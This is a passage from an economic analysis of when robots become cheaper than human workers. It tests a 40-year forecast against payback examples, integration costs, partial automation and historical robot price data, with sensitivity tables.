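In the worked example, the saving was similar, at 6 per cent. The robot replaces 0.76 of a worker, which saves $37,240 a year in labour, and costs $15,000 a year to run. That leaves the employer $22,240 a year on an investment of $160,000. The investment takes 7.2 years to earn back, and the installation lasts eight years. The return is about 2.4 per cent a year, which is less than most firms pay to borrow. If the warehouse had to pay 8 per cent on the money, the robot would cost about $28 for each hour of human work and would no longer be cheaper than the worker. A robot can therefore be cheaper than a person in a simple yearly comparison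 and still be a bad investment.

Industrial robots often do far better than this. Thunder Said Energy, a research consultancy, collected case studies in which a robot cost $130,000 to deploy on average, companies spent $100,000 for each full-time job replaced, and the investment paid for itself in 1.5 years. It concludes that robots are a strong investment wherever they can replace workers at about that price, and that the main limit is what robots can do. Anthropic's estimates suggest instead that cost is the tighter limit.

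The two can be partly reconciled. Companies don't usually publish case studies of robots that failed or that they decided not to buy, so the average probably describes the better projects. The savings also look too large to come from low-paid work. Earning back $100,000 in 1.5 years takes about $67,000 a year per job, which is more than the full cost of employing a packer. The robots must have replaced more expensive workers or saved money in other ways, such as by wasting less material. People also often no longer do the tasks that industrial robots do most cheaply, and Anthropic counts only work that people still do. The remaining tasks are mostly ones that earlier buyers considered and rejected, or that no robot could do at the time.

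A small saving for each firm also means a small gain for the economy. If robots took over the work of all 460,000 people and saved $3,600 on each, the total would be about $1.7 billion a year, less than 0.01 per cent of US GDP. The gain from automating a set of tasks is roughly their share of total cost multiplied by the percentage saved. Even if robots took over 10 per cent of work, a 7 per cent saving on each task would lower labour costs by about 0.7 per cent, and by less if the tasks were low-paid. In practice, robots would have become cheaper than workers at many tasks years before the 10 per cent mark, and the saving on those tasks would have grown by then.

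So when robots have only just become cost-competitive at a task, switching to them changes a firm's profits and output very little, though the workers may still lose their jobs. Large productivity gains require robots that are much cheaper than people.

### Making a robot work on site

Integration often costs more than the robot. Ani Kelkar, a McKinsey partner, says that in the large transformation projects he had looked at, companies spent five dollars designing safety systems and infrastructure for every dollar they spent on robots. A robot arm strong enough to lift a car door can kill somebody, so engineers have to work out where people might stand and add fences or sensors that stop the machine. Parts have to arrive in the right position for the robot. Somebody has to connect it to the software that tracks orders, test it on the real product and keep production going in the meantime.

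At five to one, the robot makes up only a sixth of the upfront cost, so a free robot would cut that cost by a sixth and halving the robot's price would cut it by about 8 per cent. The yearly cost would fall by a smaller share, because it also includes maintenance, computing and supervision. If the $160,000 in the worked example were split five to one, a free robot would cut the yearly cost from $35,000 to about $31,700, less than 10 per cent.

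| Spent on integration for each dollar of robot | Robot's share of upfront cost | Upfront saving if the robot's price halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 50% | 25% |
| $3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| $5 | 17% | 8% |

Past declines in equipment prices, on which the 40-year forecast rests, are therefore a doubtful guide to the total cost. They apply to the robot and to bought items such as conveyors and sensors, but much of the cost of integration is engineers' time, which does not get 3 per cent cheaper every year. If the robot alone became cheaper, a forecast that applied the decline to the whole cost would give too early a date.

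The five-to-one ratio comes from one practitioner, and it is unclear how far it applies beyond large projects. It may be much lower for a single packing station in an existing warehouse. A more expensive robot also lowers the ratio without making integration cheaper. Kelkar himself says the balance is changing because AI makes robots easier to program and better at understanding their surroundings, though he gives no new figure.

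Integration cost depends heavily on how many identical installations a workplace has and how long its layout stays the same. Suppose that $80,000 of the $120,000 in the example goes on design and programming, which an engineer has to do only once, and $40,000 on equipment and fitting. A company that sets up ten identical packing stations spreads the design cost over all ten, so each costs $88,000 in total instead of $160,000. On one shift, the cost of replacing an hour of human work then falls from about $23 to about $17. A chain with fifty similar warehouses can lower the cost further, but a family firm with one packing bench has to pay for the whole design unless it can buy a ready-made system.

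Integration may also have to be redone before the robot wears out. If the warehouse changes its boxes and conveyors every four years, it has to pay for integration twice during the robot's eight-year life. That would raise the cost of having the robot do an hour of human work in the example from $23 to about $33. Car makers can justify expensive lines because they build the same model for years. A factory that makes small batches of many products has to redo fixtures and programs often, and its robots may stand idle during the changes.

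Leasing changes who pays these costs upfront but doesn't remove them. Jansen expects some companies to own robots and place them in customers' workplaces for what he calls a "robotic wage". A small firm wouldn't need $160,000 at the start, and the leasing company could move an underused robot to a busier site. But fences and fixtures made for one workplace are of little use in the next, so the leasing company would want a long contract or a high fee to cover them.

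### Automating part of the work

The comparisons so far assume that robots produce all of a worker's output or none of it, but the cheapest choice is often in between. The MIT estimate that automation is cost-effective for only about 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which separates whether AI could do a task from whether using it would save money. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines how much of each task a firm should automate.

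They start from the premise that accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. A model improves as developers add data and computing power, but each improvement takes more of both than the last, and going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. The saving in labour doesn't rise in proportion. A firm should therefore stop improving the model when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, and leave the remaining work to people.

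The same reasoning applies to the packer, again with invented figures. The packer's labour costs $49,000 a year, and systems that do more of the packing are more expensive.

| Share of the work automated | Yearly cost of the system | Remaining labour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $24,500 | $34,500 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $9,800 | $29,800 |
| 95% | $45,000 | $2,450 | $47,450 |
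| All | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Automating 80 per cent of the work is cheapest. Raising that to 95 per cent costs another $25,000 and saves only $7,350 in labour. If the comparison allowed only full automation, the robot would cost twice as much as the worker and the employer would not automate, even though automating 80 per cent would cut costs by almost 40 per cent.

Li and colleagues applied this to 420 computer-vision tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be. They then used a measure of uncertainty to estimate how much human time a given accuracy would save, since a more accurate model leaves less for a person to work out. When each firm pays for its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply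 if one supplier develops a system for the whole economy, because many users then split the development cost. For many tasks, they expect partial automation to last rather than lead to full automation.

The 11 per cent isn't an update of the earlier 23 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the counting method, since a half-automated task may contribute only half its pay to the newer figure. On either estimate, firms acting alone would leave most vision work to people.

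Li and colleagues did not study robots, and their reasoning only partly applies to them. They describe accuracy as the main constraint on modern AI and physical capability as the older constraint on robots. A robot with a learned control system faces both. To handle the last few per cent of unusual parcels, it probably needs much more training and may also need a different gripper. Suppliers can copy the software to thousands of robots, as with computer vision, but they still have to build, install and maintain each robot. Sharing costs across the economy would therefore lower the cost of robots less than that of software.

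For partial automation to save money, the employer must also be able to use the time it frees. If a robot takes over 80 per cent of the packing at each of five neighbouring stations, one person can do the rest, and the warehouse needs four fewer packers. If a restaurant kitchen has one person washing dishes and a robot does half the washing, the owner still pays a full wage, and benefits from the freed time only if that person has other work to do, such as chopping vegetables.

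Partly automating welding could mean that a robot makes the long, straight joints while a welder fits the parts together, welds the awkward corners and inspects the result. The employer avoids most of the extra equipment that makes full automation five times as expensive as a person. Buying the robot could already save money and reduce the hours that welders work.

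## How fast robot prices have fallen

The 40-year forecast depends on a single rate, a fall in robot costs of about 3 per cent a year. Other estimates of the past decline range from about 3 to 10 per cent a year, mostly because they differ in what they include in the price of a robot.

### What the 3 per cent refers to

In its key findings, Anthropic refers only to robot prices continuing their past trend. 최 reports the rate as a fall in robot prices, while El Español calls it a fall in equipment costs. Neither names the price series behind it. The word "equipment" suggests the trend may cover only hardware, leaving out the engineers who install a robot and the staff who supervise it, but a columnist's word choice is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether the rate is nominal (using the prices buyers paid at the time) or real (after removing general inflation), and whether it is adjusted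 for improvements in robots.

A robot competes with a worker, so a forecaster needs to know how fast robots are getting cheaper relative to wages. Inflation alone can raise this rate by about half. Suppose wages rise by 3 per cent a year and consumer prices by 2 per cent.

| If the 3 per cent is | Robots get cheaper relative to wages by |
| --- | --- |
| A nominal rate | 5.8% a year |
| A real rate | 3.9% a year |
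| Already measured against wages | 3.0% a year |

Adding wage growth to a rate that already includes it gives a date that is much too early.

### The same price for a better robot

Suppose a factory paid $50,000 for a robot arm in 2016 and $50,000 for its successor in 2026. The old arm handled 400 parts an hour and fumbled 5 per cent of them, which left 380 good parts. The new arm handles 500 an hour and fumbles 2 per cent, which leaves 490. The factory gets 29 per cent more work for the same money, so the arm's cost per good part has fallen by 22 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent a year. A *quality-adjusted* price index shows this as a fall in price, while an unadjusted index shows no change.

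Not every improvement is worth money to the buyer. If the factory's conveyor delivers only 400 parts an hour, the new arm's extra speed is useless, and the output of good parts rises only from 380 to 392. Other improvements are valuable but hard to express as speed or accuracy. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which published an optimistic analysis of robot costs in 2015, described a Czech factory that makes electrical sockets. Its robots use cameras to find and turn the parts. Switching them to a different product takes ten minutes, and the factory does this up to 30 times a week. For such a firm, quick changeovers may matter more than anything on the robot's data sheet.

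Statisticians therefore have to use judgement when they adjust for quality, and two careful teams can get different rates from the same sales records.

### Prices since 1990

The best-known international figures on robot prices come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that has collected data from robot suppliers since 1993. It published price indices for the United States and five European countries covering 1990 to 2005, which economists have used to study how robots affect productivity and jobs. Over that period, the average price of an industrial robot roughly halved, falling about 4.5 per cent a year. Adjusted for quality, it fell by about four-fifths, or 10 per cent a year, with the adjustment accounting for more than half of that rate.

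Japan has a longer record. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) combines two sources for 1990 to 2018. The Japan Robot Association publishes sales and unit numbers by industry and application, and dividing sales by units gives an average price for, say, welding robots sold to car makers. The Bank of Japan publishes a price index for industrial robots of constant quality. The paper divides the average price by this index and treats the result as a measure of quality. For example, if the average price rises by 2 per cent in a year while a robot of constant quality gets 3 per cent cheaper, the robots people bought must have been about 5 per cent better.

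About two-thirds of the possible combinations of industry and application had no data each year, and a handful of very expensive robots pulled the averages up. The median price in 2018 was 3.6 million yen, or about $33,000. Different ways of averaging such data can give different answers, so the team tried several, including medians, averages without the extreme prices, a statistical estimate of the common trend and a model of how firms choose between robots. All of them showed quality growing more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s, by about three percentage points a year, and on most measures it fell in the 2010s.

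Japanese robots presumably did not get worse. The measure also falls when buyers move towards smaller and simpler machines, as Fujiwara and colleagues warn. They also point out that the Bank of Japan does not reveal exactly how it adjusts for quality or for which products, so any error in that adjustment would affect their results. Even so, the slowdown fits other research, which found that the prices of capital goods in general were falling more slowly than before relative to consumer prices.

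In the 2010s, the average price of a Japanese robot fell faster (or rose more slowly) than the price of a robot of fixed quality, so a forecaster using average prices would have overestimated how fast robots were getting cheaper. Extrapolating a trend that starts in 1990 could also mislead, because it includes years of rapid improvement that may not be repeated.

### Spot welding, 2005 to 2014

BCG's estimate is closer to what an employer pays, because it covers the full cost of buying and installing a spot-welding robot in an American car plant. That cost fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, or 3.4 per cent a year, without adjusting for inflation. Performance improved by about 5 per cent a year over the same period. Together the two changes give the analysis's best-known estimate, an 8 per cent yearly improvement in price and performance.

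American consumer prices rose by about 21 per cent between 2005 and 2014, so robot prices fell faster in real terms. The table compares the estimates, with yearly rates calculated from the published totals.

| What is priced | Period | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot alone, no quality adjustment | 1990–2005 | 4.5% |
| Robot alone, with quality adjustment | 1990–2005 | 10% |
| Installed welding system, nominal | 2005–2014 | 3.4% |
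| Installed welding system, real | 2005–2014 | 5.5% |
| Installed welding system per unit of work, nominal | 2005–2014 | 8% |
| Installed welding system per unit of work, real | 2005–2014 | 10% |

Four of the rates, from 3.4 to 10 per cent, are for the same welding system, and all four are correct. The 8 per cent rate adjusts for quality but not inflation, so it is not comparable with a rate that adjusts for inflation but not quality. Exchange rates complicate comparisons further, because many robots come from Japan. When the yen falls, an American buyer pays less for a Japanese arm even though it costs no less to make.

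BCG also broke down the cost of the welding system. The robot's hardware and software made up only about a quarter of the total and had become around 40 per cent cheaper in a decade. The cost of systems engineering, which covers installation, programming and fitting the robot into the factory, fell from $81,000 to $46,000, a slightly larger percentage drop. So systems engineering can get much cheaper, even though much of it is engineers' time. But spot welding is a favourable case, because car makers install large numbers of nearly identical welding stations.

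The rest of the system didn't get cheaper. Subtracting the robot and the engineering from BCG's totals leaves about $46,000 in 2005 and $54,000 in 2014, mainly for peripheral equipment such as sensors and safety barriers. BCG wrote that the cost of this equipment was plunging, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals.

A more basic problem with using spot welding as a guide is that robots were already cheaper than people at it by 2015, when BCG estimated that a robot cost about $8 an hour and a human welder $25. Anthropic's forecast is about work that people still do, and for the work left to welders a robot costs about five times as much as a person. The best-documented fall in the cost of a robot system is therefore for a task that now hardly counts in the forecast. Prices may have fallen more slowly for the jobs that remain, which could be one reason people still do them.

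### How BCG's forecasts turned out

BCG expected yearly shipments of industrial robots to rise from about 200,000 in 2014 to more than 500,000 by 2025, or more than 700,000 in an aggressive scenario. It also expected the number of robots in use to grow from 1.4 million to over 4 million. Both baseline forecasts came true early. The International Federation of Robotics has counted more than 500,000 new installations every year since 2021, and over 4 million robots in use since 2023. In 2024, the last year in the federation's series as reproduced in Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026), factories installed about 540,000. Installations would have had to rise by nearly 30 per cent in 2025 to reach the aggressive scenario.

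BCG was much less successful at forecasting how much work the robots would do, projecting that they would handle about a quarter of manufacturing tasks by 2025. American factories have roughly 300 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers. To do a quarter of the tasks, the robots would have to produce a third as much as all the workers, which means each robot doing the work of 11 people. Some fast machines running day and night may do that much, but the average robot surely doesn't.

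The cost forecasts are harder to check. BCG expected an installed spot-welding system to cost about $103,000 by 2025, a nominal fall of 2.3 per cent a year, slower than the decline it had just measured, but no public statistic tracks the full cost of such systems. BCG also forecast that the cost of a flexible "generic" robot system, one that can do many kinds of work, would fall from $28 an hour to less than $20 by 2020, below the average worker's wage. As a result, it expected robots' share of tasks in the American electronics industry to rise from 8 to 26 per cent by the end of the decade.

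Anthropic estimates that using robots for packing costs $45,400 for each worker-year of 2,000 hours replaced. That is $22.70 per hour of human work, or around $16 in 2015 dollars. By this rough comparison, BCG's cost forecast looks about right for packing, though several years late. But packing is the best case. A robot dishwasher costs about four times as much, and robots that undercut people across many kinds of work had not arrived by 2020 or by 2026. Rethink Robotics, which BCG cited as a sign of the coming wave of robots, sold machines for about $40,000 including installation and closed in 2018.

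The number of robots grew as BCG had forecast, but without the fall in costs that BCG expected to drive the growth. China accounts for most of the growth in installations since 2014, and its factories were expanding, short of some kinds of labour and in many cases subsidised. BCG's forecasting record therefore suggests that price trends should not be inferred from sales trends.

### Cheaper Chinese makers

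Chinese companies supplied more than half of the industrial robots sold in China in 2024, up from under a third a decade earlier, according to the federation. The Japanese study covers Japanese manufacturers and stops in 2018, so it includes almost none of this shift. A standard price index might also miss its effect on prices, because many indices follow the same product from the same maker over time. If a Japanese arm stays at $30,000 and half its buyers switch to an equivalent Chinese arm at $20,000, the average price falls by 17 per cent, but such an index shows no change. If the Chinese arm wears out sooner, however, the average price overstates the fall.

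Good price data on Chinese arms are scarce, but revenue figures offer an indirect sign. *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (The Robot Report, 2025) says that revenue from industrial robots fell by 5.8 per cent in 2024, while the federation's count of installations barely moved. This suggests that the average robot sold for about 6 per cent less than the year before. But the federation and Interact Analysis, a market research firm, count differently, and Interact Analysis attributed the fall in revenue to slow demand, which pushes prices down temporarily.

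Switching to a cheaper supplier also saves money only once. After a factory replaces a $30,000 arm with a $20,000 Chinese one, the next year's price depends on how fast its maker's costs fall. A few years of rapidly falling prices during the changeover are therefore poor evidence for the rate of decline over the following decades, unless competition also makes manufacturers improve faster.

### Software and new kinds of robot

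Price series for robot arms include the controller sold with the arm. They are less likely to include control software rented by the month, or updates that make robots already in the factory better at gripping. These omissions can bias the trend either way, since employers may pay for computing that is left out of the indexes and also get improvements at no charge.

New types of robot cause a bigger gap. An index can only follow a product once it is on sale, and it usually leaves out the saving when a new kind of machine replaces an old one. Universal Robots' UR5, a light arm that can work beside people without a fence, had a base price of $34,000 when BCG wrote, and the company put the average cost of installing one at around $50,000. A firm that used one instead of a fenced industrial robot could save far more than a typical year's price decline, but a price series for spot-welding systems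 would not show that saving.

The average price of humanoid robots sold by the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, partly because the company added much smaller models. Humanoids are too recent to have affected a long-run average of industrial robot prices.

### One rate for arms and cars

Most of the occupations that Anthropic lists as highly exposed are driving jobs, but price series for industrial robots do not include vehicles. A self-driving taxi is an ordinary car with sensors, computers and remote staff added. The price of the car changes slowly because car making is a mature industry, but laser scanners and computers have become cheaper far more quickly than welding arms.

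Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless taxi costs $150,000, of which $60,000 is the car and $90,000 the sensors and computers. If the car's price stays constant and the sensors and computers get 15 per cent cheaper every year, the total falls by 9 per cent in the first year. After ten years, the sensors and computers cost less than $18,000, and the total falls by only 3.4 per cent in the next year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early years would predict far too steep a decline. The price of robot arms would not be a reliable substitute, because it need not fall at the same rate as the taxi's price in any year.

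A single average rate of price decline is acceptable if the errors for different machines roughly cancel out. It is reasonable to hope they do when the forecast is for 10 per cent of all work, spread over many tasks. This is a poor assumption if one group, such as drivers, makes up much of the first few per cent of work that robots take up. Separate rates for vehicles, arms and mobile machines would be better, but the price history for vehicles is short.

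### A range of rates

The packing robot in the worked example costs $35,000 a year on one shift, of which $5,000 is for the robot, $15,000 for integration and $15,000 for running costs, including supervision. BCG's figures imply that, after inflation, the price of the robot fell by about 7.5 per cent a year and the price of the rest of the installation by about 4.7 per cent. At those rates, if running costs stay constant in real terms, the total would fall by $1,080 in the first year ($375 for the robot and $705 for integration), or 3.1 per cent. That is almost exactly Anthropic's rate, which may be a coincidence.

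The cost of a unit of work falls faster if robots' performance also improves. If robots do 5 per cent more work each year, as BCG estimated for 2005 to 2014, that cost falls by 7.7 per cent in the first year. A slowdown like Japan's in the 2010s would lower the performance gain by three percentage points, to 2 per cent a year, and the cost would fall by 5 per cent.

Running costs slow the fall in total cost over long periods, because supervision and maintenance make up more of the total as the machine gets cheaper. With constant performance and running costs, total cost would fall by an average of only 1.7 per cent a year over 40 years, even if the robot and its installation kept getting cheaper at the BCG rates. Forecasting a steady 3 per cent decline for four decades therefore means assuming that robots will need less supervision or work faster.

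A defensible estimate is that the real cost of a unit of robot work falls by 2 to 8 per cent a year, with 3 to 5 per cent the most plausible part of that range. If wages rose faster than consumer prices, the cost would fall slightly faster relative to a worker's wages, though supervision would also become more expensive. The 2 per cent rate assumes that machines get cheaper but not much better. The 8 per cent rate assumes that the price declines and performance gains of American car plants between 2005 and 2014 would continue for decades in kitchens, hospitals and shops, where no comparable record exists.

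## From past trends to a date for 10 per cent of work

Anthropic reached its 40-year figure by estimating what robots would cost for each task today and assuming those costs keep falling at the past rate. The study published three points on the resulting curve: 0.3 per cent of American working time today, about 0.8 per cent if robots became 20 per cent cheaper, and 10 per cent after about 40 years of prices falling 3 per cent a year. The other dates and shares here are calculated from those points, sometimes with extra assumptions, which are stated in the text.

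### A break-even cost for every task

A task's *break-even cost* is what an employer pays people to do it. What matters for the forecast is the ratio between the robot's cost for the same work and that amount. If a robot costs k times as much as a person, its cost has to fall to 1/k of today's level. At a steady yearly fall of r, this takes

years = ln(k) ÷ −ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to the four jobs for which El Español and 최 give a comparison, at a fall of 3 per cent a year.

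| Job | Robot's cost relative to a worker's | Years until the costs are equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packing | 0.93 | Already cheaper |
| Dishwashing | 3.8 | 44 |
| Welding | About 5 | 53 |
| Cleaning | Almost 6 | Almost 59 |

In 2066, robots would be cheaper than people for a tenth of all work, but not yet for dishwashing, welding or cleaning. They would still cost 12 per cent more than a dishwasher and nearly 50 per cent more than a welder. The first tenth must therefore come from work where robots now cost less than about 3.4 times as much as people. 최 quotes an Anthropic representative who expects physical automation to appear first in transport and logistics, where robots are already in use.

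The ratios in the table are for whole jobs, but the forecast counts tasks. Most of the extra cost of replacing a welder comes from the work around the weld, so robots may well become cheaper than people at welding itself decades before they become cheaper at the whole job.

### Seventy per cent cheaper

If costs fell by 3 per cent a year for 40 years, they would reach 0.97^40 = 0.296 of today's level. So robots would be cheaper than workers for a tenth of work once their cost had fallen by about 70 per cent. A robot that now costs $150,000 for each worker-year it replaces would then cost about $44,000. Both 40 years and 3 per cent are round numbers. If the true rate is between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent, the implied fall over 40 years is between 64 and 76 per cent.

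The 70 per cent is more useful than the 40 years, because it doesn't depend on how fast prices fall. Somebody who expects another rate can keep the 70 per cent and calculate a new date:

years = ln(0.296) ÷ ln(1 − r)

| Fall in cost per year | Years to the 10 per cent mark |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 121 |
| 2% | 60 |
| 3% | 40 |
| 4% | 30 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 8% | 15 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 15% | 7 to 8 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |

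The past record supports a fall in costs of 2 to 8 per cent a year, which would bring robots to a tenth of work in 60 to 15 years. The narrower range of 3 to 5 per cent gives 40 to 24 years. A slowdown shifts the date more than a speed-up of the same size. If costs fall by 2 per cent a year instead of 3, the date is 20 years later, but if they fall by 4 per cent, it is 10 years earlier.

Some robots have become cheaper much faster than this. One research humanoid cost around $1m when it was new in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000, according to Hindustan Times. That is a fall of about 14 per cent a year, or 70 per cent in eight years. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent in two years, whereas the projection has a fall of that size taking four decades. But these are prices of the machine alone, and the rate in the table has to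 be for the cost of getting the work done.

A faster fall in costs would bring the date much closer even if it began years from now. If costs fall by 3 per cent a year for ten years, they reach 0.97^10 = 0.74 of today's level. To reach 0.296, they then have to fall to 0.40 of their level at the break. At 15 per cent a year, that takes ln(0.40) ÷ ln(0.85), or about 5.6 years, for a total of about 16 years. If the break came after 20 years, the total would be about 24. Each year's delay in the break makes the date about ten months later.

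In the ten-year case, a forecaster looking at the price record in 2036 would see an unbroken 3 per cent trend and could reasonably extrapolate it to a date in the 2060s. Robots would instead reach 10 per cent of work in about 2042. Past prices alone can't rule out such a break, so evidence for or against one has to come from elsewhere.

### Why the curve steepens

Cutting the cost of robots by 20 per cent adds half a percentage point to their share of working time. A further cut equal to 50 per cent of today's cost adds about nine points, or about seven times as much work per dollar of cost reduction. Robots are close to break-even for very little work, because they cost several times as much as a person for most of what they can do. Costs can therefore fall for a long time before most of these tasks break even, and then many do so within a few years of each other.

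Only three points are public, but a simple assumption can fill in the years between them. Suppose that the cost ratios of all the work robots can do, which is 34 per cent of working time, form a bell curve on a scale where each step is a doubling. The points for today and year 40 then fix the curve. Its median ratio is about 4.8, and two-thirds of the work lies between 2.5 and 9.4. As a check against the third point, the curve gives 0.7 per cent after a 20 per cent price fall, close to the reported 0.8 per cent. The median also looks sensible next to the ratios for dishwashing, welding and cleaning. However, one close match is weak support for the exact shape, and a different curve through the same points would give different estimates for the years in between.

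| Years from now, at 3% a year | Cost relative to today | Cost-competitive share of working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 54% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 30% | 10% |
| 50 | 22% | 16% |
| 60 | 16% | 22% |

On this curve, going from 0.3 to 5 per cent takes 29 years, and going from 5 to 10 per cent takes another 11. In 2046 robots would be cheaper than people for one hour of work in 40. Many people would conclude by then that the forecast had been too optimistic, although it would be on track. The curve would steepen until about year 52, when robots would be cheaper than people for half of the work they can do today, and would then level off.

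Oxford Economics, an advisory firm, estimated that robots and other automation could replace 20 per cent of American jobs over the next two decades, according to CBS News' *20% of U.S. jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation*. If costs fall by 3 per cent a year, the curve reaches 2.5 per cent of working time after 20 years. To reach 20 per cent, costs would have to fall by more than 8 per cent a year, just above the range that the price record supports. Most of the gap arises because Oxford Economics asked a different question. It looked at over 800 occupations and asked whether technology that could replace most of a worker's functions was already on sale, without requiring it to be cheaper. Nico Palesch, who wrote the report, told CBS News that the potential for automation doesn't mean that all these jobs will be automated, even within five years.

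The earlier MIT study that found automation worthwhile for 23 per cent of the wages paid for computer vision tasks used the same kind of calculation and projected it forward. Even if costs halved every year, machines would not have the cost advantage in half of the vision tasks until 2026, and people would still have it in some tasks in 2042, according to Quartz. If costs fell by 20 per cent a year, the change would take decades. Costs falling at that rate would be 99 per cent lower after twenty years, whereas robots need only a 70 per cent fall to reach 10 per cent of work.

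Scale explains the long wait in computer vision. A research brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) says a system breaks even when a firm uses it enough to bring its average cost, including its share of the fixed costs, down to that of equivalent human labour. Below that *minimum viable scale*, people are cheaper. The brief found that 36 per cent of jobs in American non-farm businesses had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 per cent had one that was economically attractive to automate. A bakery might pay a few hundred dollars a year in wages for checking ingredients by eye, so a system to do the checking would save money only if it cost less than that. In *Rethinking AI's impact*, published by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Neil Thompson says the results point to a gradual spread of AI rather than a rapid displacement of workers.

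The cost of using robots also varies between employers, which a single average ratio for dishwashing doesn't show. In a hospital kitchen that runs from morning to night, a robot may already cost almost the same as a person, while in a café with a two-hour lunch rush it may cost 15 times as much. Allowing for this variation makes the curve start earlier and finish later. If Anthropic's ratios are averages across employers, and two-thirds of employers have costs within a factor of 1.65 of the average, the bell curve puts today's share at about 1 per cent instead of 0.3. But the share still takes 37 years to reach 10 per cent, compared with 40 without the variation.

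### Costs that do not fall

The 3 per cent rate is for robots or equipment, but employers also pay people to install and supervise them. If part of the cost never falls, the rest has to fall by more than 70 per cent to bring the total down by 70 per cent.

| Part of today's cost that stays constant | Years to a 70 per cent fall in total cost, if the rest falls by 3% a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 |
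| 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 70 |
| 25% | 92 |
| 30% or more | Never |

In the worked example of a packing robot, maintenance, computing, energy and supervision made up 43 per cent of the yearly cost. Even if the machine and its installation were free, the total would fall by only 57 per cent. A typical employer in that position could never reach the 70 per cent reduction through cheaper equipment alone and would need robots that work faster or require less help.

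Installation costs might not fall with equipment prices either. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, conventional factory robots work in enclosed cells, each tailored to one robot and one location. It estimates that a new large car assembly line costs $10m to $60m and can take years to build. Half of all physical work is work that robots can do only in workplaces built for them, so this engineering could be a large part of the total cost. For spot welding in American car plants, however, engineering costs fell about as fast as robot prices.

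If Anthropic applied the 3 per cent rate only to equipment, the 40 years already allow for the costs that stay constant. The table of rates would still be right for equipment prices, but the 70 per cent would be the fall in equipment prices alone, and total cost would need to fall by less than that for robots to do 10 per cent of work. If it applied the rate to the whole cost, 40 years is too early unless robots also become more productive.

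### Wages

Falling robot costs and rising wages both lower the ratio. If robot costs fall by 3 per cent a year and wages rise by 1 per cent a year, both in real terms, the ratio falls by about 4 per cent a year and the 10 per cent mark comes after about 30 years.

| Change in real wages per year | Years to the 10 per cent mark |
| --- | --- |
| −1% | 60 |
| −0.5% | 48 |
| 0% | 40 |
| +1% | 30 |
| +2% | 24 |

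If wages rise by 1 per cent a year, the estimate is 30 years if robot costs fall by 3 per cent a year and 20 years if they fall by 5 per cent. These estimates are too short if the 3 per cent already measures robot costs relative to wages, because wage growth would then be counted twice. Whether it does is unclear from the public accounts. The estimates are also slightly too short because robots need supervisors and installers, whose pay would rise with other wages.

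The forecast depends on the wages of the people robots could replace. Highly exposed workers earn $22.88 an hour, while unexposed workers earn $52.97. If robots could do the better-paid work at the same cost as the low-paid work, they would reach any given ratio of cost to wages about 28 years sooner, assuming that ratio falls by 3 per cent a year.

Pay in exposed jobs may also do worse than pay in general, as it has over the past 50 years. Highly exposed workers have an unemployment rate of 5.2 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for unexposed workers, according to El Español, so they have little power to bargain for higher pay. If robots or other machines push their wages down by half a per cent a year, robots reach the 10 per cent mark in 48 years instead of 40.

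Such a delay would not last forever. To stay cheaper than a robot whose cost falls by 3 per cent a year, packers would have to accept a 3 per cent pay cut every year, which would halve their pay in 23 years. Most would leave for other work long before that, and the minimum wage limits how far their pay could fall. The delay would also be bad for the workers, because they would be keeping their jobs by earning less.

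In a country where labour costs a quarter of what it does in the United States, robots at American prices would need 86 years to reach the 10 per cent mark at 3 per cent a year. That is somewhat too pessimistic, because local engineers and supervisors would also be cheaper. If local labour made up two-fifths of a robot's cost, the wait would be about 74 years. Rising wages would shorten it more. If wages there grew by 4 per cent a year, robots would reach the mark in about 37 years even at full American prices. By then, local pay would have roughly caught up with today's American level. All three figures assume the American mix of jobs, but poorer countries usually have far more farm work and less warehousing.

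### New abilities

The only condition Anthropic attaches to its 40-year projection is about prices. If the projection keeps the set of tasks that robots can do as it is today, it leaves out the growth in exposure, which would reach about 41 per cent of working time by 2066 at the past pace. If the new tasks had the same spread of cost ratios as the old ones, the projection would shorten from 40 years to 37. The real gain is probably smaller, because robots are usually slow and expensive at tasks they have only just learned.

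Overrating robots' abilities today would matter more. Epoch AI's review of autonomous robots found that navigation is in commercial use but most of the industrial and household tasks it examined are not. Suppose that a third of the work Anthropic rated as feasible is beyond robots, and that this third has the same spread of costs as the rest. Robots would then have to become cheaper for 44 per cent of what they can do, instead of 29 per cent, and the forecast would move to 49 years. For comparison, slowing the yearly price decline by one percentage point would move it to 60 years.

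### Errors in today's costs

Anthropic's researchers estimated the costs with help from a language model, so errors are likely. An error that affects all tasks in the same direction shifts the date by a fixed number of years, whatever the shape of the curve.

| True cost of robots compared with the estimate | Years to the 10 per cent mark at 3% a year | At 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 17 | 5 |
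| 20% lower | 33 | 9 |
| Correct | 40 | 12 |
| 20% higher | 46 | 13 |
| Double | 63 | 18 |

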